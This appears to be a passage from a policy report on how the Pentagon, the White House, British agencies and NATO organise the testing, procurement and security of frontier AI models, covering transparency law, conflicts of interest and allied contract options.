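Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many others had never raised its concerns. Having several suppliers also limits the damage if one model is compromised, as long as staff can switch quickly to another. But the Pentagon then has to test more models and rely on more companies to protect them.

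If officials followed Hegseth's January order, the new agreements permit any lawful use. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether some companies obtained limits similar to Anthropic's but worded differently. They also cannot tell what happens if a safeguard blocks a military task, which every company on a classified network will want to know after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. A company that supplies open models has less to fear, because the Pentagon can run and modify them without its help.

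### The unpublished rules for testing new models

In the summer of 2026, the White House negotiated confidential arrangements for testing new models before release. Trump's June order had set a 1 August deadline for this voluntary framework, but the date passed without a public announcement. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta on 4 August to finalise the framework, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The White House had still not published it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

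According to press reports, the framework applies only to closed models, not to those that anyone can download. Accounts differ on when companies should share their models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes a request to submit them 30 days before release, while Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, says that officials encouraged companies to share them as close to release as possible. Unlike a day or two, a month is enough time to warn the owners of vulnerable software.

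People familiar with the matter told the television station KEYT that even the companies were confused about which models the framework covered. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. Defenders of the approach said fixed rules could soon be out of date.

Lawmakers were complaining about how the White House vetted AI models even before the August meeting. In July, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said there was "far too much confusion" about the process, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The day after the meeting, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy, while technology companies had offered ideas that would keep them getting federal contracts.

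The complaint is partly fair, because a developer cannot plan around rules it has not seen, and Congress cannot judge whether officials apply them equally. But Congress shares the blame because it has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law that would replace these improvised decisions. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a similar point in an AFP article when he called for a predictable process set by law.

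### When the law requires openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the main US law on openness when outsiders advise the executive branch. It generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses an advisory group that includes people who are not federal employees. The agency must file a charter, choose members with a fair balance of views, announce meetings in advance and normally let the public attend. It must also keep minutes and make the group's papers available, subject to the exceptions in freedom of information law.

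The Act lets officials close all or part of a meeting to discuss classified information or trade secrets, if they give their reasons in writing. A forum on protecting model weights could therefore comply with the Act and still hold its most sensitive discussions in private. The public would at least know the forum's members and purpose.

Many forums fall outside the Act, however:

- Groups made up entirely of federal officials are exempt. The Super Intelligence Force appears to qualify, even if it talks to companies.
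- Officials can ask several companies for their individual views without creating a committee, as long as they do not seek the group's collective advice. The Army's exercise and the August meeting may fall under this exception.
- A body that mainly carries out operational work is exempt. Gold Eagle probably qualifies while it sorts and coordinates vulnerability reports, but might not if its members began to recommend policy.
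- A private organisation that the government consults but doesn't manage or control is usually outside the Act, following a Supreme Court decision of 1989. This would normally cover the Frontier Model Forum.
- Some national security bodies have their own exemptions. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt his office's advisory committees if he decides that national security prevents them from complying.

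The last exemption could matter because Jay Clayton, the current director, also leads the task force. If his office set up a permanent panel of AI companies, he could exempt it from the Act. The Act would probably cover the consultation in section 1513 if a fixed panel agreed joint recommendations, but probably not if the same companies were consulted separately.

Companies can easily get around the distinction between individual and collective advice by agreeing on a position through a trade association and then each presenting it as their own. In late April, the White House cyber office held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with their trade groups, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Nothing suggests that they coordinated their advice improperly, but the public has no record to check this against.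 The Pentagon could publish a list of participants and an unclassified summary after such meetings, even where the Act does not require it.

### The charge that incumbents write the rules

Critics say the confidential framework favours the companies that helped shape it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft, according to Coleman. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the rules published. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers were also unhappy.

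The companies that have already seen the framework can build the testing period into their release schedules and prepare the evidence that officials will want. A smaller company whose new model unexpectedly qualified would have to learn the rules while its customers waited.

The framework's content fits the charge less well. Companies that wanted to hold back their rivals would probably have included open models, which customers can use in place of theirs. The framework exempts open models, which leaves the testing to a few large developers, and Rasser complained that the exemption "concentrates the uncertainty" on them. Meta and Nvidia, which develop open models, were at the August meeting and may have benefited from the exemption. AFP suggested another likely motive for it, helping American open models compete with China's.

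The companies' defenders reply that nobody else understands the systems well enough. Semafor's columnist argued that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government, and that the framework mainly gives officials an early look at what's coming. He also saw reason to keep some findings private, because they could help with offensive and defensive cyber operations.

This reply is convincing about how a particular model works, but much less so about how long a release should be delayed or who should pay for security, which are questions of public policy. Outsiders can also learn a lot by testing. Britain's AISI measured the cyber skills of Mythos, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers evaluated Claude without Anthropic's supervision. The government could therefore ask developers for technical facts, write the rules itself and publish them, while keeping the test questions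 secret.

Conflicts of interest affect individual advisers as well as companies. In one newspaper article, two former White House AI advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, urged Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* noted that Buchanan also advises Anthropic. Ball joined a court brief supporting the company. These connections do not discredit their proposal, because it would subject Anthropic to audits, but readers and officials need to know about them. Federal ethics rules often require financial disclosure from outside experts who serve on advisory committees for their own judgement. The rules generally require less of members who openly represent a company.

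Officials can also have too many roles. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified sanctioning it, and now helps lead the task force on incident reporting. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence before a designation under the 2010 law, and the department conceded in California that it had made procedural errors. An assessment by someone outside the negotiations would have been more credible, whatever it concluded.

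CAISI could provide an independent check on both companies and the Pentagon, but it may be losing some of its independence. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact could help the White House respond quickly to a dangerous model, but it could also make developers wonder whether a poor test result reflected the model or their standing with the president.

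## How Britain, NATO and other allies organise it

Britain divides the work among a civilian institute that tests frontier models, an intelligence agency that leads on cyber defence, and a research laboratory in which the Ministry of Defence is one of many partners. NATO has a long-standing exchange of threat information and has more recently made agreements with individual companies. Neither the British laboratory nor NATO's industry partnerships amount to a standing forum where a defence body and frontier developers work on protecting the developers' models.

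### Britain's research laboratory

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is the closest British equivalent to the partnership the US Senate proposed. The government launched it on 25 November 2024 with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024), less than half the prize money in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* includes countering threats "to and from AI" in the laboratory's purpose, so its work covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them.

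Plexal, the innovation company that manages LASR's relations with industry, listed the other partners at the launch, including the Foreign Office, the science department, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The ministry therefore takes part through its scientists and does not convene the group. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* omits both Dstl and AISI, another launch partner, from its list, so their roles may be small.

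Among the research partners, Oxford studies AI security, supply chain risks and how well countries are prepared. Queen's University Belfast works with companies to develop and demonstrate AI-based security technology. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, does research that supports LASR's national security objectives and brings in other universities, including some in allied countries. Government bodies then work with companies to turn the results into tools for civilian and military use.

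Plexal reported that Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, became LASR's first technology partner. Cisco and the government later sponsored a call for small British companies that secure the AI supply chain. One topic was monitoring AI that runs on equipment at critical infrastructure sites, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*.

No frontier developer appears in these lists of partners. LASR can still help a power company detect a tampered component, or help a university study poisoned data on an open model. But its researchers would need a developer's cooperation to examine the weights and training process of a closed model, and a research partnership cannot compel it.

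### Who deals with the developers in Britain

AISI is the main British contact for frontier developers on testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with companies and the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. It can publish its findings, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview.

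AISI's access also depends on the US government, so a developer's consent may not be enough for a foreign institute to test its model. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which implies an interruption. A likely cause is the export controls that Washington imposed in early June on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They barred foreign nationals and overseas governments from using the models, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. In an announcement carried by WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British government said that the new evaluations followed work with developers "and the US Government".

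The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, concentrates on defending networks. Its planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find weaknesses and threats across the country, and later to repair flaws and contain intrusions. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the NCSC will first test the technology with network defenders in government and critical industries, then move to products that companies can sell widely. Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own network. This would protect a hospital or power company from a mistaken central order, but the NCSC would have to persuade thousands of owners to act during a fast attack.

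Cyber Shield also needs a way for agents from different organisations to identify and trust one another. An attacker who could imitate a trusted agent might send false warnings to the whole network. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told ITPro that the hardest part would be getting government and industry to share intelligence in a form people trust and can use.

The government has been slower to decide how frontier developers will contribute to national cyber defence. On 22 April 2026, Security Minister Dan Jarvis asked these developers at the NCSC's annual conference to help build AI-powered defences, according to *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. techUK's *Government reinforces its message that there's no excuse* reports that he wanted them to "co-develop" these capabilities with the government. A week later, Narayan told Parliament only that the government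 was considering options and that "any formal mechanism" would have to meet legal, commercial and security requirements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

By October, two government pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in official systems. The government promised to extend the work and examine how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the department for digital policy jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Ministry of Defence was not among them, although it may have separate arrangements with its suppliers.

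Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the October plans created "no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system had harmed. Based on the announcement, her criticism is sound, because the developer often holds the records needed to explain an incident.

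Britain has funded AI cyber defence faster than it has legislated for it. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 26 October the Treasury allotted £130 million to AI cyber defence, about 16 times LASR's initial budget. A minister explained that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

### NATO's industry partnerships

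The NATO Industry Cyber Partnership exchanges information about attacks. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs much of the alliance's technology, decides case by case who may join. Members can include NATO bodies, national cyber emergency teams and companies of any size. NCIA's *NATO Industry Cyber Partnership* requires applicants to come from a NATO country and to be able to contribute a "balanced share" of information.

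Members exchange threat indicators, advice on countermeasures and good practice. NCIA encourages them to report intrusions and help assess the damage, but does not describe this as a duty. Members also hold workshops to agree on common terms for threats, so that analysts at one company can understand another's warnings. Shephard Media's *NATO NCI signs new cyber agreement* (2017) describes an agreement under which NCIA and the Belgian telecoms company Proximus exchanged unclassified technical information, which NCIA fed into its round-the-clock monitoring.

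An American frontier developer, unlike a Japanese or Australian one, would meet the nationality condition and could contribute evidence from its usage logs. But NCIA's description of the partnership does not mention AI. Threat indicators such as malicious web addresses are useful against an attacker who uses AI, but they would not help anyone judge whether a developer protects its model weights or controls its AI agents.

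On 27 May 2026, NATO (2026) announced separate "non-commercial" partnerships with Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the Slovak security company ESET. They cover dialogue, information sharing, good practice and coordinated activities. NATO presented them as a response to attackers who adapt their tools quickly, but made no specific commitments on AI.

NATO leaders then endorsed a general strategy for cooperation with industry at their Ankara summit in July. NATO (2026) made participation voluntary, with no direct funding or legal effect, and kept new areas of cooperation under member governments' control. Most of the strategy concerns weapons production, and its planned tabletop exercises would test how quickly factories could increase output.

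The strategy's rules on equal treatment would complicate a forum on model security. Information in a joint forum must be available to industry from every member country, and NATO must not privilege individual companies. These rules are fair to suppliers competing for contracts, but a developer that had found a flaw that would let someone steal its model's weights would not want to describe it to every competitor before fixing it. NATO might be able to restrict such a report under its existing security rules, but a one-to-one agreement would be simpler.

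NCIA has such a direct relationship with OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in a month. This is heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many flaws NATO found or fixed. NCIA's head, Dylan Browne, said the agency would study its usage and costs to compare rival products and make better purchasing decisions, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

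OpenAI gave more evidence of results from other European users. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. ENISA and the EU institutions' emergency response team also examined 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. Poland's national team found six flaws in software for MikroTik network routers and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had seen. OpenAI chose which cases to publicise, but its claims rest partly on checks by software maintainers and a public agency.

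NATO's overall annual spending on cyber defence has also risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* by the Ukrainian agency UNN. The agency reported that about 1,300 people took part in Cyber Coalition 2026, a NATO exercise in keeping command systems running under attack.

### What allies can ask of foreign companies

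Most NATO members depend on American developers for the most capable models, and NATO itself has no power to regulate them. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, only a few countries, including Britain, could test it at first, and Germany and other European countries asked for access. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic later extended access to 150 organisations in 15 countries, some of them in the EU, but that governments still feared a political decision in Washington could cut them off.

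Allies have the most influence when they buy. A contract could require a developer to do the following:

- report the theft of weights for any model that the ally uses;
- give warning before changing or withdrawing the model;
- keep usage records for investigators;
- let the ally's own institute test new versions.

Reports under the Banks and Gillibrand bill would go to the Pentagon, so an ally that used the same model would need its own clause or a promise from the US government to pass them on.

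A contract with a developer cannot fully protect an ally from US export controls, because the developer has to obey them whatever it has promised. The ally would therefore also need an understanding with the US government, perhaps a minimum notice period before Washington restricts a model that allied defenders rely on. Running a copy of the model on the ally's own computers would keep the service going after a cut-off, if the developer agreed and the ally could protect the weights.

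Another option is to use models that Washington cannot withdraw. The German defence company Helsing and the French AI developer Mistral have agreed to build military AI together. An ally could also download an open-weight model and use it to defend its networks. It might have to accept weaker performance, but a slightly weaker tool that works throughout a crisis could be more useful than a better one that is withdrawn partway through.

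EU members can also use the EU's AI Act, which requires any company offering the most powerful general models in Europe, wherever it is based, to protect them adequately against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and civilian regulators enforce it, so a defence ministry would have to rely on those regulators for information.

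### Joint guidance from allied agencies

Cyber agencies also issue advice together. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for secure AI development with the support of agencies from 18 countries, including Australia and Japan. Under the guidelines, developers should consider threats from the design stage, check their suppliers, protect models and data from theft and tampering, test security before release, and prepare for incidents. The guidelines are advisory unless a buyer writes them into a contract.

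In a June 2026 statement, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told boards and executives to make sure that their defences would work in a real incident, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. This advice is sensible for any company that attackers might target with AI, but it does little to help a developer work out how to secure its model weights.

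NATO also supports an annual Cyber Champions Summit with its Indo-Pacific partners, which include Australia and Japan. The summit encourages governments and companies to cooperate on cyber defence, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO, Indo-Pacific partners pledge deeper cyber defence ties in Prague* (2026). Participants could use it to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks, though its stated purpose is general cyber defence, not the security of AI models.

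### Where to place the lead

The table compares the main arrangements outside the United States.

| Arrangement | Convenor | Members | Money | Output | Power to bind companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR | British government | Universities, Plexal, Cisco and public bodies including Dstl | £8.2 million at launch | Research and support for start-ups | None |
| AISI model tests | Civilian institute | Developers that grant access | Public funding | Test results, some of them public | None |
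| Cyber Shield | NCSC | Network defenders, with commercial products later | Public funding | Planned defensive agents | None announced |
| NATO Industry Cyber Partnership | NCIA | NATO bodies, national cyber teams and companies | None announced | Threat information | None |
| OpenAI's work with NATO | NCIA and OpenAI | The two parties | No price announced | Access to cyber models | Only what the parties agree |

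A civilian institute is probably the best place for testing. It does not buy weapons or negotiate the terms of military use, so a developer has less reason to fear that anything it admits will be used against it in a contract dispute. Anthropic's partnership with CAISI, for instance, continued during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But a civilian institute may know little about which military networks use a model, and it needs a secure way to pass on findings too dangerous to publish.

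Intelligence agencies are better placed to warn companies about spies because they can see what foreign services are trying to steal. But their own spying role may deter companies from reporting software flaws to them. Britain reduces this problem by giving the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) a public, defensive role, but the problem remains because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

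A defence ministry can impose security terms through its contracts and knows what would happen if a particular military system failed, so it should lead on those terms and on responding to failures in its own systems. It is a poor choice to lead on developers' unreleased models, because its authority comes mainly from what it buys and its disputes as a customer can affect security work.

Dividing the work this way risks delay. If a developer told AISI that someone had stolen a model's weights, the NCSC might recognise the thief while the Ministry of Defence was still using that model on a sensitive network. Governments that split the work like this should give developers one emergency contact and require whoever receives the report to alert the other two bodies within hours.
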